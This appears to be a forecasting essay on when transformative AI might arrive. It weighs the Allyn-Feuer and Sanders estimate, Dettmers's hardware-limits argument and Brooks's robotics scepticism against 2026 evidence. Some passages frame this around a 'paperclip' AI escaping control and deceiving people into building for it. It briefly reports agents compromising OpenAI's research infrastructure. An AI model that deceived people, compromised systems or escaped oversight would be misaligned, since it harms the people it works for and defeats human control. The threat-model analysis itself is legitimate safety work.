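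One of their supporting arguments is also weaker now. They took Anthropic's valuation of about $4 billion in early 2023 as a sign that informed investors didn't expect transformative AGI by 2043. By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualized revenue of $100 billion.

### What carries the remaining doubt

If we treat the first three steps as certain, the other seven multiply to about 10%, which is 26 times the original estimate. Treating them as certain is generous, because AI hasn't yet shown that it can learn nearly all physical jobs.

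| What we grant | Chance of transformative AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4% |
| The first three steps, at 80% each | 5% |
| The first three steps, completely | 10% |
| Those three, and no delay from regulation or from AI itself | 17% |
| Those three, and no delay of any of the five kinds | 28% |

The 28% is the 60% for robots multiplied by the 46% for chips and power. It is above the middle of the judges' range, and all the remaining doubt is about physical production. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warn that it is surprisingly hard to reach even 10%. That is true as long as the cost step stays at 16%. Someone who accepts the algorithms, the fast learning and all five kinds of good luck, but keeps the 16% for cost, gets only about 4%.

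The estimate also allows for regulation, which is a problem for anyone who uses it as a reason not to act. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect governments to step in when computers can think and talk, their costs are falling fast, and people fear for their jobs and futures. Such intervention may well delay AGI past 2043. But then the low estimate depends partly on people taking the danger seriously, so it can't be a reason for them to ignore it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who criticized the paper when it appeared, said he would usually leave regulation out because he wants to describe what happens if nobody does anything.

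Pressure for a slowdown has grown, as they predicted. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. But the delays OpenAI described in September were short. In July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, and the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of what Astra lost. A pause would have to last for years and cover much more than one model to affect a forecast for 2043.

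### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of enough uncertain steps gives a small result, even if each step is likely. Ten steps with an 80% chance each have only an 11% chance of all succeeding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for warning that AI could kill everyone, calls the misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. People commit it when they overlook routes that skip a step, or when they don't raise the probabilities of later steps enough to account for the earlier ones having succeeded.

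Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss the forecaster Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six stages with a 50% chance each. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably much stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of surviving the sixth should be higher than 50%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deny making either mistake. They say they kept the steps general so that they would cover many technical routes, and that they adjusted the later numbers for a world on course for AGI. In that world, people build chip plants and power stations far faster than they do now, and wars and engineered pandemics are more likely. They offer their estimate of 41% for 2100 as evidence that the method isn't a trick. This shows that the method can produce a large number, but the inputs for 2043 could still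 be wrong.

At least one of their probabilities doesn't seem to be fully conditional. For the chips-and-power step, they spread their probability evenly over seven levels of need, from under 100,000 silicon wafers to over a billion. (A wafer is a disc of silicon, and they assume that each holds 50 large AI chips.) But this step is supposed to assume that the AI costs under $25 an hour. A billion wafers would hold 50 billion chips. If each chip cost $1 an hour to own and run, the lowest price they consider plausible for a top chip of 2023, the total would be about $440 trillion a year. In their example, AI does a trillion hours of work a year, about a tenth of the world's total, so each hour of work would cost at least about $440. If the AI needed a billion wafers, it would therefore fail the $25 condition.

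If we drop the two highest levels of need, the chance of getting enough chips and power rises from 46% to 64%. This alone raises the final estimate only from 0.4% to about 0.6%. If we also grant the first three steps and set aside all delays, the result rises from 28% to 38%.

Ngo found a similar problem with the figure for war. Much of that risk comes from chipmaking being concentrated in Taiwan, but if the world had already expanded chip production enormously, Taiwan would probably matter much less. Sanders agreed that their figure might be too high for this reason.

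Ngo also thought the list was lopsided because it includes five kinds of bad luck that could push AI off course but no good luck, such as an unexpected breakthrough, that could put it back on course. Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer hadn't explicitly given such events any probability, and that doing so would be very reasonable and would make their estimate much higher.

This matters a great deal for an estimate as low as 0.4%. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the ten steps leave out something important, and that the true probability of transformative AGI by 2043 is 20% if they do. That possibility alone adds one percentage point, more than twice the original estimate. Multiplying the probabilities of steps works well when people can check each one. An online shop can predict its sales this way because it knows how many past visitors put something in their basket and how many of those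 paid, but nobody has comparable records for AGI.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The steps would be closely linked if AI helped to complete them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this was unlikely to make much difference by 2043. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine coal for more steam engines, and computers help engineers design better chips, but neither loop caused a sudden leap. They also doubted that a shortage of smart people was holding research back. The world has many millions of them, and only a tiny fraction work on AI because companies don't choose to pay for more.

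Sanders used OpenAI as an example in 2023. He thought it had about 400 employees, who could do the work of 800 if AI automated half the company's work. In his view, that would be great but not path-breaking.

OpenAI may now be approaching something like this. Its second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers presumably give agents the tasks they expect them to manage, so this is not 46% of all research. The agents' performance is also very uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that they failed 75% of complex tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

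Longer tasks still need a lot of human help. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity, because the tasks that agents can't do take up a growing share of researchers' effort and because computing power for experiments is limited. This is close to what Sanders predicted. Estimates of how much AI currently speeds up overall progress range from Tadepalli's 1.1 times to the AI Futures Project's 1.7.

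Even if the lower figure is right, the feedback has begun, and the agents' success rate on those shorter tasks doubled in seven months. So far the feedback mostly helps with algorithms, learning and running costs, but it can also help with designing physical things. In November OpenAI described engineers using its models for computer-aided design, circuit-board design and simulation. But even with better designs, a chip plant still takes three to five years to build.

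Cheap, capable AI could help more with the physical steps by arriving early. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed about 15 years of progress in chips, followed by five years to mass-produce the resulting chips. If AI that can do most desk work arrives around 2030, people will have more than ten years to build robots and chip plants before 2043, and a much stronger reason to pay for them.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are optimistic that both physical steps will happen, given enough time. If we grant the first three steps, use their 2100 figures for robots, chips and power, and keep their original estimates for every risk of delay, the chance by 2043 is 34%. That is too high, because 13 years is much less than 77. Someone who accepts the rest of their reasoning should probably now put the chance between 10% and 34%.

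Neither author seems to have published a revised estimate. When a reader asked in 2023 about a deadline of 2053, Sanders made an offhand guess of 3%. That is about seven times the figure for 2043, so even then the estimate depended heavily on the deadline.

### A single act by an expensive AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide scenarios of existential risk from AI into two groups, and their estimate deliberately covers only the first. In the first group, AI does a great deal of ordinary work, and people lose their place in the world to it. In the second, a superintelligence does one exceptional thing, such as designing a virus or tiny robots that kill everyone. They write that the AI's hourly cost and its ability to do most human jobs don't matter in the second group, because it only has to succeed once.

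Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that expensive AGI might exist by 2043, but their estimate leaves it out. At their price of $250,000 an hour, one brain-sized AI would cost about $2.2 billion a year to run. That is too expensive for replacing a cleaner, but a government or a large company could afford it, so the omission is large.

The 0.4% is therefore mainly relevant to power over matter, and even there it depends on conditions that the paperclip scenario doesn't require. An AI that had already escaped human control wouldn't need to run its factories for less than a human wage or finish them by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still call safety research critical, and they conclude that there is time for it.

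Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do give a reason to doubt that a costly superintelligence could do whatever it wanted. AlphaZero, a chess program from the AI company DeepMind, can easily beat any grandmaster in a fair game. They estimate that it would reliably lose if it started without its queen. An AI that begins with few resources might be in a similar position.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also imagine asking a superhuman AGI how to make more paperclips. They expect it to give much the same advice as a management consultant: buy good equipment, choose cheap metals and put the factories near sources of energy. An AI with the paperclip goal could follow the same plan if it already controlled the factories.

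## Tim Dettmers's argument from the limits of computing hardware

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected better chips to cut the cost of computing by a factor of 10 to 100 before 2043. Tim Dettmers expects hardly any further improvement. He is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, best known for methods that let large models run on less hardware. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that people who expect AGI or superintelligence treat computing as abstract, when it happens in physical machines that he thinks are close to their limits.

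Dettmers considers AI useful. A month after his essay against AGI, he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. He also disclosed that an AI model had written over 95% of that essay, mostly from his dictation.

### The cost of moving data

A chip has to bring data together and then do arithmetic on it. Smaller transistors have made the arithmetic take very little time and energy. Moving data has improved much less, because signals still have to travel along wires, and longer wires take more time and energy. Dettmers's example is the cache, a small memory inside the processor. Processors have several levels of cache that use the same technology, and the bigger levels are slower because they sit further from the circuits that calculate. He says engineers could easily put far more arithmetic circuits on a chip, but the memory couldn't supply them with data.

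Suppose a language model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), and each takes up one byte of memory. To produce the next word, the chip running the model has to read every parameter and do about two operations with each. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second and do about 2,000 trillion operations a second on one-byte numbers.

- Reading takes 70 billion ÷ 3.35 trillion seconds, or about 21 milliseconds.
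- Arithmetic takes 140 billion ÷ 2,000 trillion seconds, or about 0.07 milliseconds.

So the chip needs about 300 times as long to fetch the numbers as to calculate with them, and doubling its arithmetic speed would make almost no difference. Reiner Pope, who runs a chip start-up, describes the same limit in StationLM's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*. He says the time needed to read all the parameters sets a minimum response time, and that the memory in AI chips is "not getting hugely better".

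Chips can read the parameters less often when companies serve many users at once. If 300 people are waiting for a word, the chip can read the parameters once and use them 300 times. This works less well for long conversations, because the chip also has to read a separate stored record of each one. Dettmers calls moving those records efficiently one of the most important problems in AI infrastructure.

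### Why Dettmers expects scaling to end

Dettmers next argues that linear progress needs exponentially more resources. If a model gains ten points on some test each time its developer uses ten times as much computing, a gain of 30 points takes 1,000 times as much. He thinks most fields work like this, partly because new ideas tend to refine old ones and so add less and less. In physics, his main example, individuals could once make large discoveries, but experiments now cost billions of dollars and often only rule theories out.

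For a long time AI companies could afford this because chips were also improving exponentially. Dettmers says that performance for the price peaked around 2018, and that chipmakers have since relied on one-off features such as shorter number formats. A chip that stores each number in 4 bits instead of 16 has to move only a quarter as much data. That can't continue for long, since going from 4 bits to 1 would save at most another factor of four, and a 1-bit number can take only two values. Dettmers's research suggests that any further change of format would trade memory against speed.

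He still expects gains from the way engineers connect chips in racks and data centres, but he thinks those will run out in 2026 or 2027. After that, each further step in AI would cost exponentially more. In December 2025 he concluded that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left", and one of those years is now over.

The claim about 2018 is doubtful. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on how fast AI training can grow, says computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 each year. At that rate, a dollar would have bought about ten times as much computing in 2025 as in 2018. Dettmers would attribute most of this gain to one-off features, but he lists six of them, and that many in a row are hard to distinguish from a trend.

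There are limits to how small a transistor can get. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* explains that smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and eventually random heat could switch them by accident. But Dettmers has been too pessimistic before about ways around such limits. In an older forum comment, posted as tim_dettmers, he wrote that so many stacked memory chips failed in manufacturing that making them was barely worthwhile. Stacked memory is now standard in AI chips and is one of the six features on his list.

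### AGI that includes physical work

Dettmers complains that people in the San Francisco Bay Area leave physical tasks out of their definition of AGI. He defines AGI as AI that can do everything people can do, including economically useful physical work. He thinks AGI in this sense won't happen, mainly because training data for robots costs too much to collect and most jobs that specialized machines can't already do aren't worth automating.

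This definition makes his title less surprising. AI could do nearly all desk work by 2030 without meeting the definition, so the essay doesn't directly contradict the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which excluded physical jobs. The definition fits power over matter quite well, but his point about profit is less relevant because a paperclip AI wouldn't need to make a profit.

Dettmers argues separately against superintelligence, which many people expect to arise when an AI as good as the best researchers improves itself, becomes better at improving itself, and so runs far ahead of people. He says that self-improvement, too, needs exponentially growing resources, and that such an AI would have little left to improve. In his view, chips are nearly as good as they will get, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) is close to physically optimal, and running models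 efficiently is mostly a solved engineering problem. He concludes that a superintelligence would be good for "filling gaps in capability, not extending the frontier".

This argument has several weak points. The need for exponentially more resources prevents rapid progress only if resources don't grow exponentially, and an AI that can do research adds to them, because companies can run more copies of it. Dettmers also gives little evidence that the transformer is nearly optimal. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. If chips account for a factor of 1.4, even the slowest of these declines came mostly from something else, presumably better models and software. This year's mathematical proofs are also hard to describe as filling gaps.

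Dettmers supports his view with a comparison to biology, saying that human brains reached a physical limit because a pregnant woman couldn't eat and digest enough to feed two larger brains. Even if that is correct, the limit comes from food and doesn't apply to data centres. A brain uses about 20 watts, and a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Dettmers also argued in his forum comment that silicon could never match the brain's density of computing because it would overheat. If so, a machine as capable as a brain might have to be large and expensive, but it could still exist.

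### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu, an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, answered within a week. Fu is also a vice president at Together AI, which sells AI computing and so benefits if customers believe in further progress. According to Together AI's summary of Fu's case, *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), training leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4 often uses only about 20% of the chips' arithmetic capacity, and running models often uses less than 10%. Fu also argues that models lag behind the hardware. The models available in December 2025 had been trained on older hardware, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had hardly begun to affect results.

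The 20% figure leaves room for at most a fivefold improvement. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so even perfect use of the chips would add only as much as one year of growth at that pace. The gain would matter more if Dettmers is right that hardware has slowed, because chips improving by a factor of 1.4 a year would take almost five years to match it.

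The low figure for running models results partly from the problem Dettmers describes. In the example above, a chip that serves 15 people at once spends 21 milliseconds reading and about one millisecond calculating, so it uses 5% of its arithmetic capacity. Better software can help by grouping more requests, but it can't recover all the lost time. Dylan Patel, the head of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, holds a view closer to Fu's. He argues in Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI’s Real 100x* that the biggest gains come from designing software and hardware together.

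Dettmers and Fu discussed their essays on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026) and agreed on more than the essays' titles suggest. Both expected AI's impact to depend on how people use it. Fu said agents had become good enough to help write kernels, the small programs that control exactly how a chip does its work. This complicates Dettmers's argument about superintelligence, because if chips do a fifth of the work they could, and AI can write the programs that determine how well they are used, then AI still has substantial room to improve their use.

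### Chips and electricity in 2026

Computing capacity has kept growing quickly. In October, Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power added each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The factor was about six in 2023, and any slowing since 2024 is too small to distinguish from chance. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024.

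These figures show that companies are buying many more chips, which is compatible with Dettmers's claim that each dollar buys little more than before. Epoch AI's November estimate is a slightly better test of that claim. Using its new measure of the capacity to run AI models, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run agents, counting all chips sold to date, had grown 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. It attributed much of the growth to newer chips and expected the pace to slow. So hardware was still improving at the work companies now most want from it, though the estimate doesn't show how much of the improvement customers paid for. Some of the improvement may also be the rack-level gains that Dettmers expected to last until 2026 or 2027.

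Electricity is a more serious constraint. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, about twice as much as in 2025. AI facilities account for roughly three quarters of the increase. The agency named delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as the main bottlenecks. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can support, and companies won't build all of them.

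Three quarters of that increase is enough to run about 44 gigawatts of equipment continuously. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's current use at tens of gigawatts. If AI uses at least 20 gigawatts now, its power supply would grow at most about threefold by 2030. If computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be 39 times as large after four years, so chips would have to do 13 times as much work per watt. If work per watt rose only fourfold, capacity would grow about 1.9-fold a year.

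This supports Dettmers's expectation of a slowdown, but most of the causes aren't the ones he gives. People can build more power lines and packaging plants if they have the time and money. Suppliers may hesitate, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, because a factory for turbines or electrical transformers pays for itself only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years, and these low-margin companies have lost money on earlier booms.

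Money may also run short. In June, Epoch AI found that capital spending at five big technology companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that a leading training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030 if current growth continued. It describes the first figure as borderline plausible and the second as probably impossible unless AI becomes much more capable by then.

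### What would count as evidence by the end of 2027

Dettmers gave dates, so people can soon check at least part of his forecast. The cut-offs in this table are rough, but a result near either end would be informative.

| Dettmers's claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips no longer improve much for their price | Computing per dollar, in the same number format, rises less than 10% in 2027 | It rises 40% or more |
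| More scaling is physically infeasible | Developers have the money and power for larger training runs but can't make them work | The largest training run uses several times as much computing as in 2026 |
| Models reach a plateau | The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises less than 5 points in 2027 | It rises 15 points or more |
| AI can't do much to improve AI | AI's contributions cut costs by a few per cent | AI finds a design that is several times cheaper at equal ability |

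Total chip capacity is missing from the table because it would be a poor test. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (2026), SemiAnalysis describes the 2027 buildout in the United States as "largely locked in" and 2028 as less secure. It identifies a long freeze on permits in Texas as the biggest single risk. Growth in 2027 will therefore mostly reflect decisions companies have already made. If growth stopped in 2028 because Texas froze permits, that wouldn't show that chips had reached a physical limit.

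The plateau test matters most, and so far the evidence is against Dettmers. He wrote in December 2025 that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau, and models have improved a great deal since. But test scores alone can't settle the question. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on its index. A claim at the end of 2027 that progress has stalled would therefore also need evidence that models have stopped improving at real work.

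### A slowdown or a ceiling

If Dettmers is partly right, the most likely reason is that scaling will slow while AI keeps improving. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that training systems now grow by a factor of 3.55 a year, mostly because companies spend more on them. If spending stopped growing, cheaper computing alone would still make them grow by a factor of 1.4 a year. If each doubling of computing brings the same gain in ability, as Dettmers's rule implies, progress from computing would then continue at just over a quarter of its current speed.

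The length of this delay depends on how much more computing AI needs. If AI this powerful needs ten times as much as today's, reaching that amount would take about seven years at the slower rate instead of two. If it needs 2,000 times as much, the wait would be about 23 years instead of six. A slowdown therefore puts the danger decades away only if AI still needs an enormous increase in computing and better methods can't replace much of that increase.

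Better methods have replaced a lot of computing power before. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026) writes that Microsoft and OpenAI built a massive supercomputer to train the successor to GPT-4 and got a model that "wasn't very good". Lockwood, who spent that year supporting the training of a massive model at Microsoft, concludes that the largest machines weren't worth their cost. This is good evidence for diminishing returns from size alone. But AI still improved quickly, partly because developers found other ways to train it.

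Dettmers's own work is another example. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he describes raising a small model's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, from 0% to 24%. Much of the gain came from simple repairs to how the model used its tools. For instance, when it got a function's name slightly wrong, his software looked for the closest match. The final score was close to that of GPT-4o, which scored 25% at the time. This fits his idea of filling gaps, because the small model was catching up with a better one, but the gap was large and he closed most of it without a bigger computer.

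The objection that such AI is too far off to matter requires a ceiling on AI progress, or a slowdown severe enough to act as one for decades. The ceiling must also be low enough to rule out mines and factories run by AI no cleverer than a good engineer. The chip limits Dettmers describes don't rule these out, and he himself points to China's "dark factories", which already run without workers. If a low enough ceiling exists, it is more likely to be in what robots can do outside controlled places like these factories.

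## Rodney Brooks's case that capable robots are far off

Even a factory that runs without workers needs someone to build it, repair it and bring it supplies. An AI with the paperclip goal but no dependable robots would have to pay, persuade or deceive people into doing all of this, and people can refuse. Its power over the physical world therefore depends on machines that can do manual work, and the hardest part of much manual work is using the hands.

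The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks machines with hands that good are a long way off. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, he describes companies that plan to build humanoid robots that can do people's manual jobs just as well for less money. He calls the belief that this will happen within decades "pure fantasy thinking". Brooks began building humanoids at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1992, and one of his companies later sold thousands of them to factories. His present company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with the humanoid companies for investors' money.

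### What fingertips feel

Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes seven seconds to remove a match from a box and light it. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She can still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles, but she repeatedly fails to pick one up, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes four times as long.

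The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to gentle indentation and help people recognize shapes and textures. Others detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons also register stretch and force.

Robot hands sense much less than human hands, and most are much simpler. The usual design, still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, dates from the mid-1960s. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

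A reader of the essay objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that she can't do everything with her hands that other people can, such as finding the right object by feel in the inside pocket of a bag. His reply is a good answer to companies that promise a replacement for every manual worker, but her case also suggests that a robot with poor touch could do a lot of useful work.

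### Why Brooks thinks video is the wrong data

When Brooks wrote the essay, Tesla and the humanoid company Figure were planning to train robots on video of people doing everyday tasks. Figure said in its announcement, *Project Go-Big*, that its robots had learned to navigate cluttered rooms from such video alone. Video shows where the hands go, but not how hard the fingers press or what they feel. Someone unscrewing a jar may look much the same whether the lid is loose or tight.

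These companies hope to repeat the success of language models, which became fluent by learning from huge amounts of text. Brooks replies that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all relied on data that engineers already knew how to prepare. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands using methods that grew out of telephone engineering. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store and play back touch, so he thinks the companies are collecting the wrong data.

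Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. A robot usually learns a policy, a rule that turns its current sensor readings directly into its next movement. People often seem to follow a plan for the whole task and use touch to adjust it as they go.

Language models pose a problem for Brooks's argument. He acknowledges that nearly everyone expected a machine to need experience of the world before it could use language well, and that language models did not need it. Robots might likewise turn out not to need touch. An important difference is that language models learn from text, which is also what they have to produce, while video doesn't record the forces a robot's hand has to apply.

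### Why large walking robots are dangerous

Today's humanoids keep their balance with powerful motors and stiff legs. When a robot starts to tip, the motors put a lot of energy into the legs to steady it. If it falls anyway, the legs can swing fast enough to injure anyone nearby. Small humanoids seem fairly safe, but a robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass, so its limbs carry eight times the energy at the same speed. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size robot while it walks. He doesn't expect regulators to allow such robots to work among people until someone finds a safer way for them to walk.

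This is a serious problem for robots in care homes, but it matters much less for the paperclip scenario, because there is nobody to protect in a factory without workers.

### From research idea to economic change

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, from August 2026, Brooks argues that people make bad predictions because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds:

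- A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer.
- Hype can spread within a year.
- Going from a well-engineered product to mass use typically takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
- Reshaping the world economy takes more than 50 years of large-scale use.

Brooks's main example of how slowly new hardware comes into use is the self-driving car. In 1987 he attended a talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway outside Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's driverless taxis in 2012. By August 2026, 39 years after the talk, Waymo had a licence to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars.

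If good robot hands arrived in 2036 and then took 50 years to reshape the economy, the change would be complete in 2086, which would strongly support the distance objection. But the 50 years partly reflect how slowly firms and households change their habits, and an AI that built factories for its own use wouldn't have to wait for them.

Complex hardware can also spread faster than Brooks expects. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he lists SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket among the things that surprised him. Its total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, about 38% a year.

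### Brooks's dates

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. He updated the list in July 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, keeping the original dates. The table shows the main predictions about robots.

| Milestone | Brooks's date | His view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 "(I hope!)" | Progress on jointed hands has been very slow |
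| A robot can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | Nobody has demonstrated it, so even the product dates may be too early |
| A robot can physically help elderly people with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Already counts as correct |
| Robots deliver parcels from the van to inside the front door | No earlier than 2028 | Already counts as correct |
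| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Still open |

In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, from 2025, Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". His "no earlier than 2030" is therefore only a lower bound on when robots will have good hands.

Brooks's hope for 2040 is more useful for judging the distance objection because 2040 is only 14 years away. If making powerful AI safe takes 20 years, as in the earlier example used to test Ng's argument, 14 years isn't enough. Brooks's date for a doglike robot is much later, but a robot could dig iron ore without being as faithful or attentive as a dog.

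### How Brooks keeps score

A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. Brooks now calls his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, "wildly optimistic", but he still expects to mark both as "not wrong" when those years come. Someone who had written "no earlier than 2100" beside every item would have a perfect score so far. So the scorecard is good evidence that Brooks hasn't underestimated these technologies, but weak evidence that his dates are accurate. He also grades his own predictions and doesn't give probabilities for them.

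In July Brooks scored seven predictions before their dates had arrived. He marked six as correct and one, about weekly tourist flights to the edge of space, as too optimistic. For the two about robots, he argued that at least eight of the ten years had passed without visible progress. This seems reasonable for elderly care, where he knows of no robot that can reliably do even one of the tasks. But scoring them 18 months early only made his table shorter, so it would still have been better to wait.

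He has also changed some criteria, not always in his own favour. He had predicted that taxis that drive without any human help wouldn't operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He now counts services like Waymo's, in which people can intervene remotely, which makes it easier to prove him wrong. He still expects to be right, because Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and was aiming for ten in 2026.

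In January 2025 Brooks made another change that helps him. He added a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like something he had said would take much longer but that rely on people behind the scenes, and he wants credit for accuracy in those cases. He also predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo has arguably proved him wrong already if remote help is allowed, but he leaves that prediction open, which is hard to reconcile with the rule he relaxed.

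Brooks puts dates on his predictions and reviews them every year, which few forecasters do. Many readers in 2018 thought he was far too pessimistic, but by his own count he has been slightly too optimistic overall. This record makes his doubts about robots worth taking seriously, especially his doubts about robots working in homes and hospitals.

### What robots could do in 2026

In September 2026 Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that its robots had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed or fold towels. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that they completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model that hadn't first learned from Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour. In *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家*, the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (2026) gives the count as 237 successes in 420 trials.

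Figure ran the test itself, but the rules were strict. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房* reports that a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and that a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure. The robots had practised the three tasks elsewhere, but not in these homes or with these objects. They were also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了* (2026) describes a demonstration in which folding four towels took more than five minutes.

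Figure's robots generalized to new homes, and recordings of people accounted for most of the improvement. This is evidence against one of Brooks's claims. His essay says that humanlike robot hands don't generalize well beyond the task in a video, and in July he complained that demonstration "homes" were film sets with wide, clear walkways. The robotics company Physical Intelligence, in *π0.5* (2025), calls generalization a bigger challenge than dexterity. If that is right, Figure has made progress on the main problem.

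The test reveals little about touch, however. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson as saying that folding towels doesn't take much force or fine finger control, and that precision of one to three centimetres is enough. Lighting a match takes much finer control. Figure has also started to add touch sensing to its robots. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a robot with cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingertips, so the charge that Figure relies on sight alone is out of date.

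*Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) is a better test of Brooks's argument. The experimenters chose 26 tasks in which touch matters, including uncapping a pen, closing a zip and moving an egg, and ran each one 20 times on real robots. On the hand used for 20 of the tasks, their most successful system succeeded 46% of the time without touch. Adding raw readings from touch sensors raised this to 56%, and passing those readings through a network already trained to interpret touch raised it to 73%. On a second hand, used for the other six tasks, raw readings didn't help that system, but the trained network raised its success rate from 57% to 75%.

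These results support Brooks's view that touch matters and that a robot needs a good way of processing it. But they also suggest that researchers are already finding one. *Dex-X* (2026) reports a way to get some of the data that video lacks, by having a simulated hand practise movements from human videos and sense simulated forces at its fingertips. The resulting real-world robot picked up a cube in 28 of 30 attempts, compared with 11 without touch and 14 without sight. Picking up a cube is easy compared with most manual work, so this result doesn't show that the method would work on harder tasks.

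The most reliable result of the year came from a much narrower machine. In *Robots are finally folding towels*, DeGeurin (2026) reports that a purpose-built robot from the French company Gobano worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry, picking white towels from a heap with its pincers and folding them. Gobano says the robot succeeded 99.5% of the time, at 68% of a human worker's speed. At that speed, it would fold about as many towels in 18 hours as a person could in 12.

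Humanoids have done some factory work too. During a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in 2025, Figure's robots placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one part every 50 seconds. Salvador notes that BMW added safety barriers. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that the humanoid companies' robots had shown no practical work, which seems wrong given this pilot. His claim that a profitable deployment is more than ten years away may also be tested early. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

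### Machines that don't look like people

A paperclip AI wouldn't need robots that can make beds. Industry already uses about five million robots, nearly all built for particular jobs, and mines and steelworks can be designed around machines. Brooks agrees with much of this. He attacks the claim that one humanoid can do every job, and in the January scorecard he suggests that "the new dexterity may turn out to be special purpose". For example, suction grippers have become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles, and packaging companies have chosen materials that suit the grippers. Gobano's towel folder is also special purpose.

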